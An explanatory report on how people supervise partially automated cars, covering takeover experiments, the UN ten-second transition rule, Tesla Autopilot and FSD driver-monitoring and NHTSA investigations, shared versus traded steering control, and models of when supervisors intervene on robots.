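One weakness in the evidence on trust is that drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just driven into a rubbish bag has an obvious reason to say the car should have avoided it. Inattention also played a larger part than the phrase "eyes on the object" suggests. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) analysed the whole drive for 54 of the participants and found behaviour before the hazard that was associated with crashing. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, the warning signs were looking little at the road ahead, staring too fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to the reminders. Looking little at the road was the most common sign, found in 70 percent of those who crashed. Expectation and inattention probably reinforce each other, since a driver who trusts the car has less reason to look.

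The 28 percent figure also doesn't measure how often supervisors fail on public roads, where hazards are less contrived, but similar crashes do happen there. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes one from December 2022, on a straight, well-lit urban expressway. A car with Level 2 assistance switched on ran into an engineering vehicle at a construction site marked with cones and signs, without giving any warning or takeover request.

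Pipkorn then tested the same kind of event with a takeover request. Drivers on the test track were free to do other things while the car drove itself, and the car issued the request before the obstacle appeared. None of them crashed. They did better than the supervisors, even though they had paid less attention than the supervisors were supposed to pay. Pipkorn attributes this to the clear request, which leaves no doubt about who has to act. But the request also gave the drivers time to return to ordinary driving before they met the hazard, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of clarity from the benefit of time. A car can also issue such a request only if it detects the problem early enough, and in the first Volvo tests the whole difficulty was that the automation did not recognise the object.

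### Whether it helps to have something to do

Watching the road with nothing else to do may not be the best preparation for taking over, if drivers who are free to do other things can take over safely. Azimi and colleagues investigated this by comparing three conditions before a takeover request, in which drivers only watched the automated car, held a conversation, or did an auditory memory task.

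The drivers who only watched seemed to be under some strain. They rated the mental demand at 3.9 on average, compared with about 2.7 for those doing the memory task, and wrist sensors recorded more of the small changes in skin conductance that accompany arousal. Measurements of blood oxygen at the front of the brain were broadly consistent with this. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for a rare emergency puts drivers in a distinct, unsettled state, which may leave them less consistently ready than a light, controlled task would. They recommend that designers consider giving drivers something undemanding to do.

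The driving results give this little support. Drivers took practically the same time to get clear of the hazard in all three states, and the tasks affected how steadily they controlled speed and braking only in some combinations. The type of hazard did matter. The pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than the crashed car, but this comparison is uncertain because the pedestrian tended to come earlier in the session, and drivers may have been better prepared by the time they met the crash. Azimi and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may also have dropped the memory task and started watching the road when they expected a request. The experiment therefore suggests that a task for the ears and mind does little harm, which agrees with the pooled data from Zhang and colleagues, but it has not shown that such a task makes takeovers safer.

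The 2025 experiment with 57 drivers measured readiness in another way. Besides situation awareness, Liang and colleagues looked at spare capacity, which they define as

spare capacity = task capability − task demand,

or how much a driver feels able to handle, minus how much the situation seems to require. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how each takeover would go from the driver's age, experience and driving style, and then checked how much the predictions improved when they added awareness or spare capacity.

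Better awareness was associated with faster responses, especially reflexive ones like reaching for the controls. Spare capacity was more closely associated with the quality of the takeover, judged by the drivers' own ratings and the car's path. If that holds up, a louder alarm could shorten takeover time without improving the driving that follows. However, the drivers filled in the questionnaire after each takeover, so those who had just done well may have rated their spare capacity higher. The air traffic controllers in Willems and Truitt's study had also misjudged their own awareness.

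### The ten-second rule

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which covers the first Level 3 cars, sets a timed procedure for takeover. The car must issue a request, called a transition demand, for events known from the start, such as the driver's motorway exit, and for events that come up on the way, such as roadworks. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. Pipkorn explains that under the 2021 text the car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre.

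The rule's ten seconds is more than three times the pooled mean takeover time and longer than the roughly nine seconds implied by the 2026 review. An earlier review of 17 studies, cited by Zhang and colleagues, concluded that ten seconds was adequate. But some of Pipkorn's drivers looked at the road less than usual for 15 seconds. The rule gives most people enough time to take control of the car, but some will still be working out what is around them when the time is up.

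At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then slows at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal limit for such a stop, it needs another 163 metres, so a car whose driver never responds travels more than half a kilometre. Pipkorn points out that the requirement assumes the car can detect trouble more than ten seconds ahead. A map can give that much notice of a motorway exit, but there is no way to get it for an object that appears when the car in front swerves. The car has to handle that case itself, whereas at Level 2 the driver is responsible for it.

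Stopping also has risks. A stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it, and driverless taxis face the same problem of where to stop. A driver who wakes up halfway through the manoeuvre may also make things worse by grabbing the wheel. But under the UN rule a driver who does nothing should end up in a stopped car, whereas in the Volvo tests a driver who did nothing hit the obstacle.

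Level 3 cars have been slow to arrive. Honda leased a small number in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, then the regulatory limit. The limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023, but carmakers have not rushed to use it. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for limited use on certain roads, but a month later Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class. Most drivers who use automation on a motorway in 2026 are therefore still supervising a Level 2 system, with no guarantee of a takeover request before something goes wrong.

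The global rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 cover automated driving in general, not just lane keeping, and also require a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond. Countries still have to bring them into their own law or approval systems before carmakers can build cars to them. The evidence for whatever time budget a carmaker then chooses will come largely from volunteers in simulators who knew a takeover request was coming.

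## Tesla's driver assistance and the effort to keep drivers attentive

A Tesla owner using driver assistance does much the same job as Uber's safety driver in Tempe, but without the training. Tesla has sold two such systems, both Level 2. Autopilot steers within the lane and controls speed and following distance, so it is mainly useful on motorways. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also follows a route through town, making turns and responding to traffic lights. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes an Uber driver whose car drove him through San Francisco, past a construction zone and up a hill to a parking space. He estimated he relied on the system about 95 percent of the time.

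With either system, the driver must watch the road constantly and step in without waiting for a request. According to Sukheja, in *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep*, Tesla tells buyers on its website that FSD's features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous".

For years Tesla checked attention mainly through the steering wheel. A sensor measures torque, the slight turning force of a hand on the rim, and the car warns the driver if there has been none for a while. The sensor does not detect where the driver is looking. A driver can doze with a hand hanging from the wheel and pass the check, while an attentive driver with a light grip may get a warning. In older Teslas, drivers could fool the sensor by jamming an orange into the wheel, according to InsideEVs.

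Since 2024 the main check has been a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. According to Digital Trends (2026), Tesla's manual warns that this check does not work if the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. The car can fall back on the torque sensor, but *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) notes that a driver can pass that check just by resting their hands on the rim. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep at about 100 km/h on the Trans-Canada Highway with two children in the car. A US congressman has cited a news report that collected 43 videos of sleeping Tesla drivers. The videos suggest that the checks can miss even a sleeping driver, but they can't show how common this is, because nobody films the drivers whom the alerts woke up.

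### Parked emergency vehicles and the 2023 recall

In August 2021 the US regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Autopilot because Teslas using it had repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier crashes. An attentive driver can usually see such a scene from far away. Fortune (2022) reported that by June 2022 the agency had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, which had injured 15 people and killed one.

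IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes and looked for patterns in 467 of them.

| Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|
| 211 | The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe |
| 111 | The car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident |
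| 145 | The car left the road in conditions with poor grip |

In dozens of these crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to brake or steer and did neither, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. Most drivers in the takeover trials needed less time than that for their first control action. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers engaged, given how little it required them to do, and that this had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of it and what it could do. The crash counts don't show whether Autopilot made crashes more likely overall, because they include neither the miles driven nor any crashes it prevented.

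The 111 accidental switch-offs are a different problem from inattention. Turning the wheel far enough switches off the automatic steering, and a driver who doesn't notice may let go of a car that is no longer steering itself. Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, described a similar mistake in August 2026. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, he bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly assuming that the system was on, and his car veered into oncoming traffic. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, had criticised displays that make such mistakes easy. In a Volvo and a Mercedes they examined, a small steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the automatic steering stopped working properly. A driver who was watching the road, as instructed, would notice this only by chance.

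In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The recall was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, made the automatic steering simpler to switch on and off, added checks that the driver was paying attention, and could suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the update was adequate. Quartz reported that the agency cited crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

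Some crashes were to be expected after the update, since no alert prevents every crash. A high recall completion rate means only that most of the recalled cars received the software. Determining how much the update helped would require comparing crash rates on similar roads before and after it.

### Warnings when the cameras cannot see

NHTSA's current engineering analysis, EA26002, concerns FSD and covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. An engineering analysis is the stage at which the agency decides whether to seek a recall. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it added software to detect when conditions such as glare or dust had degraded the cameras' view and to warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect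 common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

Tesla started work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is examining six more incidents and believes limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to intervene. The agency asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asked for studies of drivers' reaction times and a list of what drivers may do with their hands. It questioned 15 public statements, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout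 conditions" and a video, shared by Elon Musk, of a driver making espresso and leaning back out of reach of the wheel. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the system is defective.

Drivers can see fog or low sun, but it is much harder for them to tell how badly it affects the cameras, because the car may keep steering smoothly after it has lost track of the vehicle ahead. Bainbridge described the same problem in process plants, where a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Checking where drivers are looking does not help with this problem. The drivers on Volvo's test track were looking at the obstacle but expected the car to avoid it.

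### Fairfield, and a former Uber executive's crash

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes with flares and cones while it investigated an earlier fatal crash. According to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*, the 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that Full Self-Driving (FSD) was on.

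When Digital Trends reported on the crash, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact. If it was, as the driver claimed, FSD failed to respond to a marked closure and the camera failed to stop a sleeping driver from continuing at freeway speed. If it was off, this was an ordinary case of falling asleep at the wheel. The car's data logs could show whether FSD was on, but until they do, the crash is weak evidence about FSD. It still closely resembles the crashes that led to the Autopilot investigation five years earlier.

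Raffi Krikorian ran Uber's self-driving division, where he spent years training safety drivers to step in, but he failed to do so in time when his own Tesla crashed. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, published in *The Atlantic*, Krikorian (2026) argues that the near-perfect performance of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) makes drivers complacent. He was awake, and it was a Sunday drive through residential streets he had driven hundreds of times. His Model X was making a turn under FSD when the steering wheel jerked, and within seconds the car hit a concrete wall. He had a concussion, his children were unhurt, and the car was a write-off.

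Visconti reports in *Tesla FSD almost killed a former Uber autonomous vehicle chief* that the car's logs confirm Krikorian turned the wheel. He first used FSD on motorways and grew comfortable using it elsewhere after months without an incident. His expertise evidently did not protect him from complacency. TechRadar quotes him objecting to "asking humans to supervise systems designed to make supervision feel pointless". It remains unclear whether a more alert driver could have avoided the crash, because Krikorian's memory of it is hazy and he pieced some of it together from his son's account.

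Only Krikorian's name appeared on the insurance report, and he compares this to Elish's moral crumple zone. Courts do not always blame only the driver. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019, and in February 2026 a judge upheld the verdict of about $243 million.

### The defence: crash statistics and attentive owners

Tesla reports one crash per 5.3 million miles driven with FSD and one per 2.2 million miles driven manually, according to Autonet's *Bivši šef Uberovog odjela za autonomnu vožnju zabio Teslu u betonski zid*, an article in Croatian. If FSD accounted for the whole difference, it would prevent 58 percent of crashes. Some inattention might then be an acceptable tradeoff, since people driving manually also look at their phones and fall asleep.

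The comparison depends on where and when people use the system. Suppose FSD made no difference to safety, and cars crashed once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles in town. If 80 percent of FSD miles but only 30 percent of manual miles were on motorways, cars would crash once every 2.5 million miles with FSD and once every 1.3 million miles without it. FSD would look nearly twice as safe because of the roads alone. Comparing the same types of road would remove this bias, but drivers can also switch the system off when driving gets difficult, which leaves the harder miles in the manual total.

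In a letter published in June 2026, Senators Edward J. Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised further objections (Senator Edward J. Markey's office, 2026). They wrote that Tesla compares different kinds of crash outcomes, and compares its new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before the crash, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. And its automatic data collection may miss crashes that damage a car's communication system.

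The 2.2 million figure describes other Teslas, so the objection about older cars doesn't apply to it. The five-second window matters only when FSD gets a car into trouble and the driver takes over more than five seconds before the crash, which is probably uncommon. The more serious problem seems to be that drivers choose when to use FSD. Even a fair comparison would measure the driver and the software together, so it would not show whether crashes are rare because people supervise well or because they seldom have to intervene.

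*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Fridman and colleagues at MIT, provides better evidence that people can supervise automation. The researchers recorded Tesla owners over about 323,000 miles of everyday driving, 35 percent of them with Autopilot on. They examined nearly 19,000 Autopilot disengagements, many in tricky situations, and judged that drivers had stayed "functionally vigilant", meaning attentive enough to notice and respond when it mattered. One explanation they offered was that Autopilot struggled often enough to teach drivers its limits.

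*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites experiments that agree with this. In those experiments, automation sometimes improved situation awareness in drivers who had a reason to stay attentive, probably because it freed them from steering. A supervisor who is motivated and regularly needed may do quite well.

But the MIT study covered too few miles to be good evidence about crashes. Its drivers used Autopilot for about 112,000 miles, and at one crash per 2.2 million miles, only about 0.05 crashes would be expected over that distance. Even a crash rate several times higher would probably have produced none. Because the study examined disengagements, it was also more likely to capture hazards that drivers noticed than ones they missed. And Autopilot disengaged about once every six miles, often for routine reasons, which gave owners frequent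 practice at taking over. Guy Mangiamele, who runs a vehicle-testing firm, told reporters in 2026 that Tesla's current system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before making a mistake. If so, today's owners have much less reason to expect one on any given trip.

A later MIT study, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando and colleagues, 2021), was less encouraging. It found that drivers looked at the road less, and took longer glances away from it, before they switched Autopilot off than after. This is consistent with the earlier finding, since a driver can look away more and still respond to most hazards, but it leaves less time to react when something happens suddenly.

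### What happens after weeks of use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has studied how drivers' behavior changes as they get used to automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers, ten of whom drove a Volvo that could steer within its lane. After a month, these ten were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using this feature, such as taking both hands off the wheel or handling a phone. Visconti cites a larger IIHS figure, that drivers who had used adaptive cruise control for a month were six times more likely to reach for their phones.

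These samples are small, and a month is short compared with years of ownership, but the change is what we would expect if drivers were becoming complacent. Carsten and Martens cite other studies in which highly automated driving reduced the time people spent looking at the road by 30 to 70 percent. More distraction doesn't necessarily mean more crashes, because the automation may prevent enough of them to compensate.

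IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, looked for such a benefit in crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW cars. In 2024 they reported no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by automatic emergency braking and warning systems. Some Nissans with partial automation did have lower crash rates, but this was also true on slow roads where drivers were unlikely to be using it, so something else about the cars was probably responsible. The records did not show whether the automation was on when a crash happened, and they did not cover Teslas. The findings therefore weaken the general claim that Level 2 makes driving safer, but they cannot refute Tesla's figures for FSD.

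### Stricter cameras and alerts that end in a stop

In March 2024 IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems on how well they guard against misuse. It rated eleven poor, including Autopilot and FSD, and only one acceptable. IIHS wanted a system to monitor both the driver's eyes and hands, escalate its alerts quickly, and slow the car if the driver still didn't respond. These standards are a sensible response to the research on distraction, but a good rating is not evidence that a system leads to fewer crashes.

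Stricter camera monitoring should help most with the cases that are easiest to define, such as sleep and long glances at a phone. An infrared camera can see through many sunglasses, and a car could block its automation when the camera has no clear view of the driver's eyes. But even a reliable camera measures only where people are looking. In 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free motorway system that monitors drivers with a camera, hit stationary cars in fatal crashes in Texas and Pennsylvania.

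The evidence on escalating alerts is stronger, but mixed. In another IIHS study, published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggering 3,858 attention warnings. Most responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. As the weeks passed, they triggered more first warnings but let far fewer escalate. The alerts changed the drivers' behaviour, but part of what they learned was how long they could look away or keep their hands off the wheel before they had to respond. A driver who nudges the wheel is awake, but may not be aware of the road.

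If a driver ignores every alert, the car can slow down and stop. The United Nations rules for driver assistance require such a response, and the Dutch regulator provisionally approved FSD under them in April 2026. If the driver has fainted or is deeply asleep, stopping is likely to be safer than continuing, provided the car stops in a sensible place. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes in October 2025 in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged had stopped in live freeway lanes. Other vehicles struck them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla redacted its account of why the cars had stopped, so these may not have been responses to inattentive drivers, but the crashes show that stopping in a live lane can be dangerous.

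### Should the driver and the car steer together?

Cameras and alerts are meant to keep people watching a car that drives itself. Another option is to give them part of the driving. David Abbink and Joost de Winter of Delft University of Technology debated the two approaches in front of students for ten years, then wrote up the debate with their colleague Bastiaan Petermeijer.

The debate contrasts two ways of dividing a task between a person and automation. In traded control, which Autopilot and FSD use, the two do the same task at different times, so one steers while the other waits or watches. In shared control, both act at once. Abbink defended haptic shared control, in which the car applies gentle forces to the steering wheel or accelerator. The driver feels the automation's intended action and can follow it or push against it without switching the automation off.

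Abbink argues that haptic shared control lets drivers continuously feel, through their hands, what the automation is doing. They can feel it pulling the wrong way before the car has moved far, and they stay in the habit of steering. This is active engagement in the strict sense, and it fits Wickens and Kessel's finding that people who were steering detected changes faster, partly by feel. Abbink's most striking evidence is a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while all those with traded control went off the road.

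De Winter replied that a complete sensor failure just before a curve, with a driver who doesn't understand the system's limits, is a rare combination. He argued that in ordinary driving, shared control gives little benefit over manual driving and creates its own problems. De Winter and colleagues cite these simulator results.

| Measure | Manual | Haptic shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the lane centre, narrow road | 0.087 m | 0.074 m |
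| Average distance from the lane centre, wider road | 0.23 m | 0.14 or 0.16 m, depending on the design |
| Variation in the time gap to the car ahead | 0.48 s | 0.49 to 0.55 s |
| Average speed | 105.7 km/h | 113.3 km/h |

The higher speed suggests that drivers gave up some of the added safety by going faster, though the study that measured it also found that gradually weakening the guidance above a set speed could prevent this. Drivers may also find it annoying when the wheel resists a lane change they want to make, and the system can't help them if they switch it off.

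De Winter's other main argument concerns emergencies. In a simulator, automation steered around a pedestrian, either alone or by guiding the driver's hands. To represent errors, the researchers sometimes made it steer into oncoming traffic. De Winter calculated the expected number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies, assuming that the automation steers correctly in 99 percent of them and into traffic in the rest:

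collisions = 1,000 × (0.99 × c₁ + 0.01 × c₂),

where c₁ is the share of cases that end in a collision when the automation is right and c₂ the share when it is wrong. If the automation acts alone, c₁ is 0 and c₂ is 1, giving 10 collisions. Strong guidance through the wheel gives 55, and weak guidance 228, because some drivers resist even when the car is right.

This is a good argument for automatic emergency steering, but it does not settle how to divide the work at Level 2. The calculation assumes that the automation detects the emergency. The researchers also tested automation that did nothing, which is closer to a Tesla failing to respond to a parked police car. In that case, traded control produced more collisions than shared control. De Winter acknowledged this result but left it out of the calculation, arguing that such failures would be rare. He and Abbink disagree about how rare they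 are. Abbink accepts that traded control is best once automation is reliable enough for the manufacturer to take responsibility for it.

Petermeijer proposed a compromise based on how complex the environment is. Traded control suits places where the automation can ask for help early or bring the car to safety by itself, such as a well-marked motorway. He favours shared control where the automation may fail without notice, because the driver is already acting. City streets are in the second group, and he thought traded control was acceptable there only if drivers kept their hands near the wheel. FSD uses traded control on city streets and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

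His curves relating performance to complexity are hypothetical, and few experiments have compared the two approaches directly. In one test-track comparison, the same automation guided a car too close to a parked vehicle, and drivers preferred correcting it through a shared wheel to taking over completely. Petermeijer also warned that drivers who have used shared control for a long time might keep both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else. The Volvo trial partly supports this concern, since requiring hands on the wheel did not improve responses, but the automation was doing the steering in that car. Experiments have not yet established whether drivers who share the steering stay alert after months of use.

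## When a supervisor and a robot disagree about what is safe

Whether people share the steering or only watch, they can step in at the right moment only if they know roughly what the machine can still do. Suppose a robot vehicle is heading for a fallen tree at 20 m/s, and a supervisor can stop it by pressing a button. The stopping distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/2a, so a robot that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 33 metres. The supervisor doesn't know that figure and relies on an impression of how well the robot brakes.

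| Braking the supervisor believes in | Distance at which the supervisor steps in | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | The robot stops with 17 m to spare |
| 6 m/s² | 33 m | The robot stops just in time |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | The robot hits the tree at 10 m/s |

If the robot has detected the tree, the pessimist in the first row steps in needlessly, because the robot would have braked by itself at 33 metres. If the robot has not detected the tree, a supervisor who takes one second to react needs 53 metres to stop it, because it travels 20 metres before it starts to brake. The robot therefore hits the tree at about 6 m/s if the pessimist starts to react at 50 metres, and at about 18 m/s if the optimist starts to react at 25 metres.

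### Two safe sets for one robot

The distances in this example mark the edges of safe sets. A safe set contains all the states from which a system can still avoid harm, given how it moves. Here a state is the robot's distance from the tree and its speed. At 40 metres, the robot is inside its safe set if it is moving at 20 m/s and outside it at 25 m/s.

McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, used safe sets to model when people intervene. They describe the robot's true movement as

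ẋ = f(x, u, d),

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, u the control and d a disturbance such as a gust of wind. A function l(x) is positive when the robot is clear of obstacles and negative when it is inside one. The value V(x) is the lowest l that the robot will reach from state x if its controls do their best to avoid the obstacles and the disturbance does its worst. The safe set consists of the states where V(x) is at least zero. In the braking example, with no disturbance and with l as the distance to the tree,

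V = distance − v²/2a,

which is the gap left once the robot has stopped.

The supervisor believes that the robot moves according to f_S, which may differ from f. This belief produces a different value function, V_S, and a different safe set. The supervisor may also want a margin, μ. The model predicts that the person will step in when

V_S(x) = μ + w,

where w is random noise with a mean of zero, because people judge distances imperfectly and their reactions vary. For someone who believes in 4 m/s² and wants no margin, V_S reaches zero at 50 metres, while the true V is still 17 metres. If the robot has detected the obstacle and would have avoided it, McPherson and colleagues call the intervention a false positive.

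They took the idea from research suggesting that people predict how objects will move by running a rough simulation in their heads. Their goal was to build better teams of people and robots, and they did not try to verify that supervisors think this way.

Nobody can observe f_S directly, but a robot can record where a person intervenes. McPherson and colleagues start with a list of candidate beliefs, compute the value function for each, and look up its value at every point where the person intervened. Under the right candidate, those values should cluster around a single number, the margin. For each candidate, the best estimates of μ and the noise are the mean and variance of the values. The most likely candidate is the one with the smallest variance.

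Suppose a supervisor stops the robot 50 metres from an obstacle when it is moving at 20 m/s, and 12.5 metres away when it is moving at 10 m/s. If the supervisor believes the robot can brake at 4 m/s², the distance to spare is zero both times. A belief of 6 m/s² fits less well, because the distance to spare would be 17 metres the first time and 4 metres the second. Observations at 20 m/s alone could not distinguish these explanations, because a supervisor who always steps in at 50 metres may think the brakes are weak, or may judge them correctly and want 17 metres to spare.

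The robot can then start avoiding obstacles at the edge of the supervisor's estimated safe set instead of its own. A person who sees it cross that edge can conclude that it has missed the obstacle, so stepping in is not a false positive. McPherson and colleagues prove this for an idealised supervisor without noise. In the braking example, the robot would begin braking gently at 50 metres. A supervisor who saw no braking by then would know something was wrong and would have another 17 metres, or 0.8 seconds, to press the button.

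### Three rules for avoiding obstacles

To test the idea, McPherson and colleagues simulated robots that moved at a constant speed and could only steer. Each participant drove one with a keyboard for a minute, then watched robots head for an obstacle and chose when to intervene. The researchers used the 440 interventions to estimate each person's safe set, with different maximum turning rates as the candidate beliefs. One person's interventions best fitted a robot with three quarters of the true turning rate, whose turning circle would be a third wider.

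Finally, the participants supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles. A robot had a 20 percent chance of failing to detect an obstacle as it approached, and the supervisor could save it by removing the obstacle. Supervisors lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash, and a new obstacle then appeared elsewhere, so clearing the whole screen was pointless. Each team followed one of three avoidance rules.

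| Rule | Where the robots turned away | Needless interventions per trial | Predicted, relative to standard | Observed, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Edge of the true safe set | 12.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | Edge of the supervisor's estimated safe set | 7.3 | 55% | 58% |
| Cautious | Edge of the true safe set, with obstacles treated as twice their size | 4.7 | 29% | 37% |

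Both alternatives led to significantly fewer needless interventions than the standard rule. The model also predicted the size of the reductions fairly well from the earlier interventions, which is better evidence for the model than the reductions alone. But the cautious rule required no knowledge of the supervisor and did at least as well as the learned rule, though the difference between them was not significant. The learned rule's advantage was shorter detours for nine of the 11 people analysed.

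Participants did not prefer the learned rule to the cautious one, and their trust did not measurably rise compared with the standard rule. McPherson and colleagues suspect that people cared more about understanding the robots' behaviour than about short routes. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain in trust. More importantly, the researchers counted crashes but did not report whether any rule led to fewer of them, so it remains unclear whether people who made fewer unnecessary interventions were better at catching obstacles the robots had missed.

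The learned rule could probably have done better. The robots turned away at the average point where the person had intervened, so the person would have acted first about half the time. Turning away two standard deviations earlier should prevent more than 97 percent of such interventions, but would make detours longer.

### Supervisors who expect too much

McPherson and colleagues assumed that supervisors never overestimate the robot. They required each person's safe set to lie inside the true one, and excluded anyone whose interventions implied otherwise. They recruited 12 people and analysed data from 11, so this rule probably removed one. The assumption does little harm if the aim is to reduce needless interventions, but it leaves out the more dangerous mistake, in which an optimistic supervisor steps in too late. A robot that adopted the same beliefs would also turn away too late.

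Nearly all the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track had made this mistake, and airline crews who dismissed a stall warning had made a similar one. In *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) tested how much such beliefs matter by putting 78 drivers in a simulator with adaptive cruise control. Half had done well in a short quiz about the system and then got detailed training. The other half had done badly and learned little more than how to work the controls.

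On a longer test afterwards, the well-informed drivers answered 92 percent of the questions about the system's limits correctly, and the poorly informed drivers 47 percent. Most of these questions were true-or-false, so 47 percent is about what guessing would give. In the simulator, the cruise control then failed to detect a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a car driving near the edge of its lane. Among drivers who switched the system off, the poorly informed ones tended to do it later and came closer to the hazard. Five poorly informed drivers and two well-informed drivers hit the motorcycle. One driver in the well-informed group hit the car.

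Eight collisions are too few to show how much knowledge reduces the risk. The groups also differed from the start, since 18 of the well-informed drivers had used adaptive cruise control before and only three of the others had. Still, the braking example would lead us to expect such delays from people who overestimate a system. In another event, where the cruise control did respond to a slow vehicle ahead, sixteen poorly informed drivers left it on, compared with nine well-informed ones. Knowing a system's limits may therefore sometimes lead people to intervene when the system would have managed without them, though caution is sensible when closing in fast on a slow vehicle.

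Owning the car does not reliably correct the mistake. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers* (2022), Carney, Gaspar and colleagues followed 37 people for six months after they bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Their average score on the same kind of test rose from 69 to 75 percent, a change that fell just short of statistical significance, while their confidence in their answers rose from 71 to 84 percent of the maximum. Twelve of them ended with a score of only 67 percent but confidence of 90 percent. This group's knowledge seemed to slip over the six months, partly because the researchers sorted owners by their final results, but the gap between knowledge and confidence at the end is real.

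People also have to guess how a system will behave where they have never used it. Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, lent commuters a Tesla for a working week and asked them to use Autopilot only on a divided highway. Of the nine interviewed afterwards, four thought Autopilot could handle roundabouts, red lights and intersections. Only two knew that none of the car's systems could. The sample is tiny, but these drivers already owned cars with adaptive cruise control and had just had two training sessions.

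A success in difficult conditions can have the same effect. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 users of Tesla's FSD. One concluded that "the car saw everything" after it got through a storm so heavy that it was hard to see out of the windscreen, but getting through the storm did not show that the car had seen everything.

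Some drivers feel safe because they think they can step in when the car gets something wrong. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 people testing an early version of FSD. They found 26 remarks that linked the car's braking with feeling safe, and in seven of these the car had not braked as the driver wanted. One driver kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Another braked manually whenever the car slowed too late for a stop sign, and had never felt unsafe.

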